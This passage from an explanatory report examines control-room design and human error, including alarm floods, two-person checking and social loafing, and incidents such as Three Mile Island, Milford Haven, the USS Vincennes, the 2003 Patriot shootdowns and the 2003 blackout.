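| Make the plant's status recognisable at a glance, with charts as well as numbers | NUREG-0700 | Fairly good, from the manufacturers' test |
| Leave out unnecessary text and decoration | ISO 11064 | Some, from the success of Calm Water |
| Use a plant diagram to explain how functions relate | NUREG-0700 | Mixed, since a functional overview beat one based on a diagram |
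| Use the same conventions on every display | Both | Weak, because the Halden experiments did not isolate the effect |
| Don't let individuals change the shared view | NUREG-0700 | None of these experiments tested it |

Even for advice with fairly good support, the tests compared complete displays, so they can't show how much each piece of advice contributed. The functional overview also kept some of the plant's physical layout, so its success doesn't justify abandoning diagrams.

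A fixed view lets operators learn where everything is and prevents anyone from replacing a reading that a colleague needs. But some of the operators interviewed wanted to choose long-term trends for the overview, and the successful design in the manufacturers' test reserved an area for displays the crew selected. A sensible compromise is to fix most of the screen and leave a small part adjustable.

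### The valve light at Three Mile Island

A well-designed display can still mislead operators if its signal does not measure what they need to know. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the main supply of cooling water to the steam generators failed on 28 March 1979. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it.

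The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that a control room light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close a valve, not whether the valve had closed. The Commission noted that the plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year before the accident.

Other instruments showed signs of the leak. BTW Media's *three mile island control room instrumentation accountability* lists a hot drain pipe, rising radiation, a filling sump and falling pressure. Operators stopped the leak after about 2 hours and 22 minutes by closing another valve. To find it sooner, they would have had to connect these readings and doubt the indicator light.

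The operators also had no direct reading of how much water covered the reactor core, so they relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that regulates pressure. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressuriser. The water level there rose, so the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

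Water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure drops, so a display relating temperature to pressure could have shown the crew how close the reactor's water was to boiling. They would still have had to know why that mattered, and the commission found that their training had not specifically covered the danger.

A simpler problem had delayed the operators at the start, when closed valves were keeping emergency water from reaching the steam generators. According to the commission's account, quoted in a Physics Today article, two lights indicated that the valves were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The operators took eight minutes to discover and open the valves.

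Regulators later required plants to provide a display of the main safety readings. For valves, designers can show the command and the measured position side by side, as Information Rich Design does. If the controller has ordered a valve to close but the position line stays at open, the operator can see that the valve is probably stuck. The position sensor can also fail, so operators still benefit from comparing its reading with the flow through the valve.

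### When alarms arrive too fast

More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident. Engineers call this an alarm flood, a period in which alarms arrive faster than operators can read and act on them.

Another flood of alarms preceded an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the accident. A lightning storm upset the plant in the morning, and staff kept one unit running when they should have shut it down. Liquid hydrocarbons flowed into a vessel whose outlet valve was closed, although the control system showed it as open. The vessel filled and overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, which burns off waste gas. About five hours after the storm began to disrupt the plant, one of those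 pipes failed, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

In the last eleven minutes or so, two operators received 275 alarms, about one every 2.4 seconds. HSE also found that the control panel's graphics did not give the necessary overview. A display relating inflow, outflow and level, like the one for the tank, would have suited this fault well, because liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it, whatever the valve indicator showed.

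Two documents give widely used limits for alarm rates. EEMUA 191, an engineering association's guide, rates an average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable in normal running, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. After a major upset, it rates fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. ISA-18.2, an American standard, defines an alarm flood as starting when one operator receives ten alarms in ten minutes.

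These are practical guidelines, and operators don't suddenly fail at the eleventh alarm. A rough calculation shows why the numbers are so low. If an operator needs 30 seconds to read an alarm, find the relevant screen and decide what it means, ten alarms take up half of a ten-minute period, and twenty leave no time to fix anything. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 125 alarms in ten minutes, which would have taken more than an hour to work through at that rate.

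### Fewer alarms without losing the cause

Alarm floods usually begin because one fault has many consequences. If a pump that fills a water tank stops, the operator may get alarms for the pump, low flow, low pressure and a falling level, followed by others from equipment that uses the water. Each alarm made sense to the engineer who added it, but together they make it hard for the operator to find the most important one.

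Designers can reduce the number of alarms by grouping related ones under one message, such as "supply pump trouble", which the operator can open for details. They can also mark which alarm came first, and suppress alarms that are meaningless in the plant's current state, such as a low-flow alarm for a pump that staff have turned off for maintenance. A short delay may be enough for alarms that switch on and off repeatedly.

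Removing a large share of alarms may not end an alarm flood. If the Milford Haven system had suppressed nine alarms in ten, about 28 would have remained. Each operator would have received 12 to 13 alarms in ten minutes, still above the American threshold.

Suppressing an alarm is risky when it has more than one possible cause. Suppose the system hides a tank's low-level alarm whenever the supply pump stops, because the level is bound to fall. If the tank also has a leak, the operator won't see the alarm that might have revealed it. Marking the first alarm can also mislead, since a slow sensor may report the original fault after its consequences have set off other alarms.

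A better rule would compare the actual fall in level with the fall the pump failure should cause. With no inflow and an outflow of 5 cubic metres a minute, the tank should lose five percentage points a minute. The system could hide the alarm while the level falls at about that rate and restore it if the rate reaches six points a minute. This takes more design work and depends on accurate meters, so it is probably worthwhile only for equipment whose failure would be serious.

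Operators also need a way to see which alarms the system has suppressed, and suppression should end when the conditions that justified it end. Otherwise a quiet screen may mean either that the plant is safe or that the alarms are off. Alarm software can also fail without anyone noticing, as it did before the North American blackout of 2003.

### Who can hear and see whom

Operators also learn about problems from each other, and how well they can do this depends partly on where they sit. In *Collaboration and Control* (1992), Heath and Luff studied a control room on the London Underground where a line controller managed the trains and an information assistant made announcements to passengers. The two sat close together, facing a large diagram of the line.

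The assistant listened to the controller's calls while doing other work, so when the controller asked a driver to wait at a platform, the assistant could announce the delay without being told. Controllers sometimes read timetable changes aloud as they worked so that colleagues could hear them without stopping to listen to an explanation. Staff also glanced at each other and at the diagram to see what a colleague was dealing with.

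Overhearing a colleague's phone call saves time in an emergency, because one call can inform two people. It works only if the listener knows the colleague's job well enough to recognise what matters. The study is good evidence of how experienced staff coordinate, but it did not measure how much worse they would have done in separate rooms.

In *Virtuality in Human Supervisory Control*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues compared teams that shared a room with teams that worked apart using telephones and video. They recruited 24 teams of four at a university and assigned half to each arrangement. Each person ran one area of a simulated gas network. Changing the total flow of gas was expensive, so a person who needed more gas did best to find a colleague who could take less.

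Teams in the same room kept their costs significantly closer to the best achievable than remote teams did. Six of the twelve remote teams had periods without any communication, but none of the teams in the same room did. Costs were no different when the display showed a realistic picture of the network than when it showed abstract shapes that predicted the network's state at the end of the shift.

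Participants who shared a room may have had an advantage because they could overhear each other, see each other's screens, or start a conversation more easily. The task rewarded coordination heavily, and the participants had only about an hour of training. Experienced operators with fixed routines for calling each other might lose less by working apart. Swissgrid's specialists, for example, already coordinate with control rooms abroad.

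#### The drawbacks of an open room

Conversation that helps one person can distract another. If each person talks 10% of the time, independently of the others, a person in a room of three will have at least one colleague talking 19% of the time, rising to 61% in a room of ten. These shares would be higher in an emergency, when people most need to concentrate.

Stanton and colleagues review research on two other drawbacks of working in a group. People who take turns to suggest ideas in a group produce fewer than the same number of people working separately, partly because waiting to speak interrupts their thinking. The presence of others tends to improve performance on simple or familiar tasks and impair it on complex or new ones. These studies did not take place in control rooms, but their findings suggest that a group could have trouble diagnosing an unfamiliar fault.

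Even in an open room, people may not all see the same things. Some of the nuclear operators Braseth and Fernandes interviewed warned that a colleague standing at the large display could block it, and that people at the back might not be able to read it.

A reasonable layout would seat people close together if they often need to act on each other's calls, as the controller and the assistant did. On the Swiss shift, the switching and redispatch desks would be within earshot of each other, since a delayed repair affects both. People whose work rarely overlaps can sit further away, and a specialist working on a difficult diagnosis should have somewhere quiet to go. Operators who use headsets to cut the noise need another way to share what colleagues would otherwise have overheard.

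## Do two people watching catch more than one?

An employer who fears that the balancing specialist on the Swiss night shift will miss a fault in the load-frequency controllers could ask a second specialist to watch them too. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants often use a second person in this way. If each watcher misses one fault in ten, and one person's misses have no bearing on the other's, both will miss the same fault only once in a hundred:

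1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100

A third watcher would reduce this to one in a thousand. The same reasoning leads engineers to duplicate pumps and sensors. But people, unlike pumps, may try less hard because they know they have a backup. Two people may also miss the same faults, for example because they use the same display. The table shows how each problem could affect the detection of 1,000 faults.

| | Missed by each watcher | Missed by both |
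| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent watchers who make a full effort | 100 | 10 |
| Independent watchers who try less and miss twice as many | 200 | 40 |
| Watchers who make a full effort, but 50 faults don't show on their shared display | 100 | 53 |

In the last row, each watcher misses the 50 hidden faults and 50 of the other 950. Together they still miss the hidden faults but only about three of the others, so trying harder would barely help. Only a severe drop in effort would do as much damage. Each watcher would have to miss about 316 faults before the pair did no better than one careful person.

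### Crews of one and two

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task when responsibility for it is shared. For instance, people pull a rope less hard in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment closer to monitoring, in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone.

Skitka's second experiment for NASA, which tested training, also compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch the gauges and map while working through a set of multiplication problems. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

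Pairs did not make significantly fewer omission or commission errors than individuals. Across both groups, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or about 31%. If two people watching independently each missed 31% of the events, both would miss the same event only about 0.6 times in six.

The experiment can't show that loafing was to blame, because nobody measured how often each person looked at the gauges. The sums may have kept the co-pilots too busy, or they may have noticed problems and not spoken up in time.

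### When people believe someone else is checking

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), measured checking directly. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes, ordering chemicals, exchanging coolant, and monitoring an automated system that diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. Participants had to open two readings to check a diagnosis fully.

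Some participants worked alone. The others believed that a partner behind a partition was checking the same diagnoses, and that only the pair's joint result would count. The researchers then counted a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it.

| | Full checks out of 144 |
| --- | --- |
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person who believed they had a partner | 85 |
| Two people who believed they had a partner, combined | 125 |
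| Two independent people, each checking as often as someone alone | about 137 |

The last figure is a calculation. People working alone skipped about 22% of the diagnoses, so two of them would both skip 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5%, which is 7 of the 144. The estimate is rough because it uses averages and assumes that both people are equally likely to skip any diagnosis.

The pairs made 125 checks, which was not significantly more than the 112 made by people working alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. Their averages suggest that it cancelled about half, since the pairs gained 13 checks and independent watchers would have gained 25. That estimate is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −6 to 31, which includes both no benefit and the full benefit.

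The changes over time are more worrying. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less. By the third of the twelve four-minute blocks, the pairs had lost most of their lead. The whole session lasted 48 minutes, far less than a real shift.

Because the automation never failed in that experiment, it couldn't show whether fewer checks meant more missed failures. Cymek's later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), found that they did. People who shared the task individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs together did no better than one person. Suppose someone working alone finds 80% of failures, and sharing the task cuts that by a quarter, to 60%. If two people sharing the task miss failures independently, together they find 1 − 0.4², or 84%, which is four percentage points more than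 one person working alone.

Another group in the same paper also shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked and detected about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals. In the example, restoring each person's rate to 80% would raise the pair's rate to 96%.

### Checking one after the other

Often the second person checks after the first has finished, as when a second nurse recalculates a dose. Cymek and Manzey tested this in 2022 with quality checks in a simulated chemical plant, and Cymek (2024) summarises the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. Second checkers who could see the ratings of a very reliable first checker checked much less and missed more defects. When they couldn't see the ratings, neither person reduced their effort. Pairs still found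 more defects than individuals in both arrangements.

The second checker's performance also depends on how good the first checker seems to be. In an earlier experiment with documents, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. People similarly check automation less once it has proved reliable.

Cymek then gave participants only one task, searching blurred images for a rare letter, much as radiologists search for tumours. In the first experiment, the second person did not see what the first had marked. People working alone found 40% of the targets. Two people working independently at that rate would together find 64% (1 − 0.6²), and the pairs found 71%.

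Pairs beat the prediction because their members did slightly better individually than people working alone, although that difference could easily be chance. Given how many targets each member found, pairs would have found about 73% if the partners' misses were independent. So the partners' misses overlapped very little. This result fits a task in which people overlook visible targets more or less at random, but it is weaker evidence about faults that no display shows. The pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 per 320 images against 1.6.

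In the second experiment, people in the second position saw marks that supposedly came from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for people in the first position and 7.6 for people working alone. The marks stopped for the last quarter of the images, as if the partner had become tired. People in the second position then found 34% of the targets, close to the 36% found by people working alone.

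Seeing a partner's results therefore did much less harm here than in the chemical plant. Cymek suggests that a heavier workload may encourage loafing. That would fit the 1993 complacency experiment, in which people monitored well until they had other tasks. If so, a second watcher with no other duties would be worth more than a colleague who watches between other jobs, but would also cost more.

These results qualify a more pessimistic conclusion by McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023). Their review, *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, covered nine studies outside healthcare and found none in which two people detected errors better than one. The 2016 experiment illustrates how little a small study proves when it finds no difference.

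### A robot as the first checker

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) replaced the first checker with a robot. The 42 participants looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, either alone or after a robot arm had apparently inspected the boards and marked the defects. The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the task but missed five in the last quarter.

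People working with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while people working alone found 4.2. Yet both groups searched about the same area for about the same time, and rated their effort and responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues think the people working with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. Some students in the life-support experiment likewise opened the right readings without taking them in.

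The difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes that a robot partner could not have made people more careful. The difference may also have little to do with teamwork, because people who expect a machine's marks to be complete could behave the same way without thinking of the machine as a partner.

Adding the robot still reduced the number of missed defects overall, even though the person contributed less than they could have. The robot marked 19 of the 24 defects in its worst quarter, and the person found about three of the rest, for a total of about 22. People working alone typically found about 19 of 24.

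### Can adding people make things worse?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004) sets out Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*: one event can defeat all the supposedly separate safeguards at once, people shirk when others share the job, and people who feel safer take more risks.

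Norman also cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed after more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Someone had apparently installed switches upside down. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but a mistaken assumption they all shared would explain the failure equally well.

For shirking, Sagan used a simple model. A lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards otherwise act independently,

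group effectiveness = 1 − (1 − individual effectiveness)ⁿ

where n is the number of guards. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on how the loss is modelled. In Bunn's versions, each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by a fixed fraction of what remains.

| Number of guards | Loss of 15 points for each added guard | Loss of 15% for each added guard | Loss of 5% for each added guard |
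| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found the collapse in Sagan's version implausible, because experienced organisations use large numbers of guards at many sites. More colleagues can also make guards more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn found no public data showing which curve is right, and suggested collecting some from exercises with mock attackers.

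A second guard helps in all three versions, so Sagan's argument is a better reason to doubt the value of a fourth or fifth watcher than of a second.

The third reason, greater risk-taking, could cancel the benefit even if nobody shirks. If Swissgrid added a second watcher and then ran its lines closer to their limits, the pair would catch more faults but have less time to deal with each. The experiments with pairs can't show this effect because the researchers kept the system the same.

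### Groupthink

People who watch together may also talk each other into the same mistake. The psychologist Irving Janis developed an influential theory of this problem, known as groupthink, in the 1970s. Kaarstad and colleagues gave 22 licensed nuclear operators a list of causes and remedies from that theory. The operators most often chose a leader who isn't impartial, a lack of methodical procedures, and high stress as causes. They could not add their own, so the answers show which parts of the theory they found believable rather than what actually misleads crews.

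In interviews, two crews said a confident statement from one person can stop everyone else from looking for alternatives, and suggested that the leader speak last or not at all. But they thought an indecisive leader might be worse than a strong one. They liked crew briefings because people can voice doubts and everyone gets "aligned". Those aims can conflict if the crew aligns before people have voiced their doubts.

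A simulator study at Halden tested whether it helps to seat an advisor farther from the shift supervisor. Five licensed crews each worked through six scenarios with a shift technical advisor, whose job is to give independent advice. The advisor sat beside the supervisor, at a separate desk in the same room, or in another room, and could always see and hear what the crew did. Experts judged that the advisor did the job best from the other room. They saw groupthink in all three arrangements, but least often in that one. The advisor's location had no effect on the crews' overall performance. Kaarstad and colleagues point out that groupthink arose only briefly, so it may have had little effect on scores for a whole scenario.

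Evidence from five crews is weak, but it suggests an exception to the advice to seat people close together. Two specialists who must coordinate benefit from overhearing each other, but someone whose job is to question the crew's diagnosis may do it better from further away.

### How to assign two watchers

These findings suggest four measures, though researchers have not tested all of them.

| Measure | Example on the Swiss shift | Tested? |
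| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate evidence | The second specialist reads the frequency from a different instrument | Not in these experiments |
| Separate first judgements | Each specialist notes a diagnosis before hearing the other's | Yes, with mostly favourable results |
| Named responsibility | The rota says who checks the controllers at each hour | Not on its own |
| Individual feedback | Each specialist learns which test faults they caught | Yes, and expecting it prevented loafing |

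Of the four, only separate evidence helps with the 50 hidden faults in the opening example. If the second watcher's instrument shows them, a careful pair could get back to missing about 10 faults in 1,000. That calculated gain is large, but an experiment would also have to count the false alarms and the time lost when the two instruments disagree.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports the best direct test of separate judgements. In the study, 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The chemical-plant experiments also suggest that separate judgements work better, although hiding the first person's marks made little difference to pairs in the letter search.

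Requiring two people to check something does not guarantee two independent judgements. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) cites a hospital study in which staff complied with over 90% of mandatory double checks of medicines, but made independent checks in only 1% of cases. In the rest, the second person presumably already knew the answer they were supposed to confirm.

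Naming who is responsible may not be enough, though it seems sensible because each person then knows that nobody else will do their part. The people who worked with the robot missed more defects than those who worked alone, even though they felt just as responsible.

Feedback is hard to give when real faults are rare. A record of how often each specialist checked would help, but it could reward people who open a reading without taking it in. Airports deal with this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays to see who detects them. A control room could do the same with false readings in a simulator, or very cautiously on the live display.

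A second check also takes time. Human Reliability describes a patient who waited many hours to be fed because of a required check. On the Swiss shift, diagnosing an overload took 90 of the 300 seconds available, and even with a fast alarm the whole response took 290. If the second specialist waited for the first to finish, another 90 seconds would make the order far too late. Both would have to diagnose the overload at the same time and agree beforehand who decides if their answers differ.

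## What happened when crews had minutes or seconds and misread the situation?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. Early in the flight, seven people in the ship's control room had the aircraft selected on their consoles, where they could read its altitude. The plane climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it, yet several of the crew reported or remembered that it was descending.

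The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the ship's recording tapes with the crew's testimony. The American military was investigating itself, and officials removed names and secret material before publishing the report, but the tapes are unusually good evidence of what the equipment showed.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

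The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and military aircraft share.

| Local time | Recorded altitude | On the ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:17 | Take-off | Radar detects the aircraft 47 nautical miles away |
| 10:20 | 6,160 feet | A crew member reports a possible F-14 |
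| 10:21 | 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | About 10,000 feet | The aircraft reaches 20 miles, and the captain decides to wait |
| 10:23 | 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, the captain begins to hear that it is descending |
| 10:24 | 12,950 feet | The ship fires two missiles at a range of 10 miles |

The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. For most of that time he was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

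#### Where the altitude was

The ship's combat system, Aegis, links radar, computers and missiles. Its four large screens, each 42 inches square, gave the captain and senior officers a shared view of the battle. They showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its current altitude. An operator could also attach a label of up to 24 characters to an aircraft.

To find the altitude, a person had to select the aircraft on a console and read a number from a text display. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, they also had to remember an earlier number. The captain didn't usually check his own text display, because he thought his operators were better trained to read it.

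The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, who called out the aircraft's progress on a busy voice circuit. The investigators suggested that he mixed up range and altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. This is plausible because the aircraft was recorded at 12 miles away and 12,370 feet at the start of the last minute. Someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" and took the numbers for thousands of feet would have pictured a steep dive.

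Two Navy medical specialists offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit the situation they expect. Both explanations could be true, but the psychological one is harder to check because the tapes can't show what the coordinator was thinking.

#### How one signal became an F-14

Military and civilian aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. Flight 655 sent only a civilian code. But when the ship's identification supervisor selected the flight at take-off, his device kept monitoring the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds, because the zone it covered did not move with the aircraft. The device briefly picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought this code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground and reached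 the ship with the help of weather that carried radio signals unusually far.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put "F-14" on the large screen. Anyone who looked at the screen then saw an identification, with no sign that it rested on one brief signal. The information coordinator queried the aircraft again and got only a civilian reply, but remained convinced it was an F-14.

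The label also affected the ship's warnings. On the military distress frequency, the crew addressed an "Iranian F-14". An airliner's pilots would not have thought this meant them, even if they had been listening. The crew then took the pilots' silence as further evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

The crew had other information. The supervisor had looked at the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members recognised the flight as a regular airliner, and their captain judged that it was not a threat. The Sides had its own radar and no F-14 label on its screen, which supports the case for giving a second watcher separate evidence. But the aircraft wasn't heading for the Sides, so that ship's captain had less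 reason to worry.

The captain's chief air-defence adviser passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout on his own console. He later told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew were reliable. He was also handling radio reports to headquarters, and a less experienced officer had taken over the post that normally provided a second check.

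#### Did the wrong altitude cause the shooting?

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data. General George Crist, who reviewed the report, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the country's most senior officer, disagreed. He argued that an unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship and ignoring warnings would have counted as hostile anyway, and that 13,000 feet was still low enough for an attack.

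There is strong evidence that the crew misread the situation and spread the error by word of mouth. It is less clear that reporting the correct altitude would have saved the airliner, because before anyone told the captain it was descending, he had already told headquarters that he intended to fire.

### What the Navy changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended letting crews show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty also asked for research on stress. The Navy's programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which began in 1990, studied displays and training.

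Its researchers built a prototype display that drew an aircraft's recent altitude and range as a track, so that crews could see whether it was climbing. The display also listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the aircraft was doing. On the Vincennes, such a list could have shown the crew one military signal on one side and repeated civilian replies on the other. When experienced officers tried the prototype in simulated air-defence scenarios, they asked fewer questions to clarify the situation and took more of the defensive steps it called for.

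The training taught crews to offer information before anyone asked, to notice signs of overload in each other, and to review their teamwork after each exercise. Trained teams did better in simulators than teams without it. These tests involved few teams and compared whole packages of changes, so they can't show which change mattered most or how much of the improvement would carry over to a battle.

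### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The equipment in the Vincennes's control room had the right altitude, but people overlooked it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the first error came from Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, and its crews acted on that error. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

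Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for over 35 years and led the laboratory's study of the shootings. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything it detected would have been a real threat. Patriot watches much lower airspace, where friendly aircraft are common and easier to misidentify.

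#### The Tornado

On 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the aircraft's transponder wasn't answering queries, although it seemed to the crew to be working.

According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. The system indicated that a missile was coming towards their battery, and the lack of a transponder reply was consistent with this.

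FlightGlobal says the battery was in "autonomous mode", which refers to its communications and doesn't mean that it fired by itself. Working alone, the crew was less likely to learn from others that a friendly aircraft was in the area. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that urged commanders to avoid autonomous units and operate the system manually.

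British and American officials emphasised different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the transponder was one of several contributory factors. The British inquiry also criticised Patriot's criteria for classifying targets, the crew's training and the rules for firing. Its account is more useful to a designer because any air force must expect some transponders to fail.

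#### The F-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

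Hawley says the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The second shooting therefore resulted from more than belief in a false alarm, because the new safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to fire. A display that showed the officer "ready: will fire automatically" might have helped more than another warning to trust the system less.

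#### Training and time to object

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found three main shortfalls. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, air-defence units shared too little information, and Patriot's operating methods, its displays and the software that crews had learned to trust were better suited to heavy missile attacks than to this war.

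Hawley adds that the Army had cut training and assigned less experienced people to its crews after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War. Training relied on rote drills, which prepared crews to carry out an engagement quickly but not to question one. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone has to press a button. Kahn and colleagues note that a person confirmed the engagement in some of the incidents.

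More time alone would not have helped a crew that didn't know what to check. Patriot crews also couldn't wait until they were certain, because ballistic missiles arrive quickly. Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. After the F-18 was lost, the US Air Force required Patriot units to get its permission before firing, which Hawley considers too slow for many missile attacks. No more missiles came, so the rule wasn't tested during the war.

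Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) argue in *The Human Side of Automation* that faster threats make automation unavoidable, and that supervising it requires different training from operating a system by hand. The Army has since taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script.

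#### How the Navy used Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis because both systems can identify threats and fire without a person's approval. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft, and its training material warned that the transponder equipment could be wrong. Aegis crews can also automate separate steps, such as querying transponders, without letting the system fire by itself.

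That flexibility is an advantage over Patriot, whose automatic mode Hawley describes as mostly all or nothing. But the comparison can't show that the Navy's approach is safer, because the two services had different missions and the accidents happened 15 years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also say that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft and that the crew failed to recognise this. The official investigation doesn't support the claim about Aegis. The system recorded the civilian code and the climb, but Crowe pointed out that it could not identify types of aircraft. Military aircraft could also send civilian codes, so the crew had to interpret the evidence. They interpreted it badly, but they did not overrule a correct identification by Aegis.

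### The blackout of August 2003

The operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had far more time than either military crew. On 14 August 2003, failures on the company's network grew into a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced how the operators lost track of the grid's condition.

| Time | On the grid or its computers | In the control room |
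| --- | --- | --- |
| 13:13 | Voltages are low | An operator is already asking power plants for support |
| 14:14 | The alarm software stops working | Nobody notices |
| 14:32 | A line has briefly disconnected | A neighbouring company calls, but the operators have seen no alarm |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and fails | No alarm sounds |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines fail | Operators begin to realise that something is wrong |
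| 16:05 | A fourth major line fails | It is too late to stop the blackout from spreading |

The alarm software gave no indication that it had failed. Computer staff learned that servers had failed and restarted them, but did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working. The important alarms never reached the operators, who took the quiet screen to mean that the grid was normal. At Three Mile Island and Milford Haven, by contrast, crews had so many alarms that they could not find the important ones.

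Operators could still find readings from the network if they looked for them. But the control room had no map board, a large wall diagram of the main lines and power plants. The task force thought one might have shown the operators where lines had failed. This case supports shared displays better than most of the experiments do, because an overview could have revealed a problem that nobody had a reason to search for. A map board would have helped only if its data didn't depend on the broken alarm software.

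The low voltages did not make the danger obvious either. Dispatchers told the task force that they were consistent with past experience. An operator can be worried enough to ask for more support without suspecting that the grid will collapse that afternoon.

#### More than a software fault

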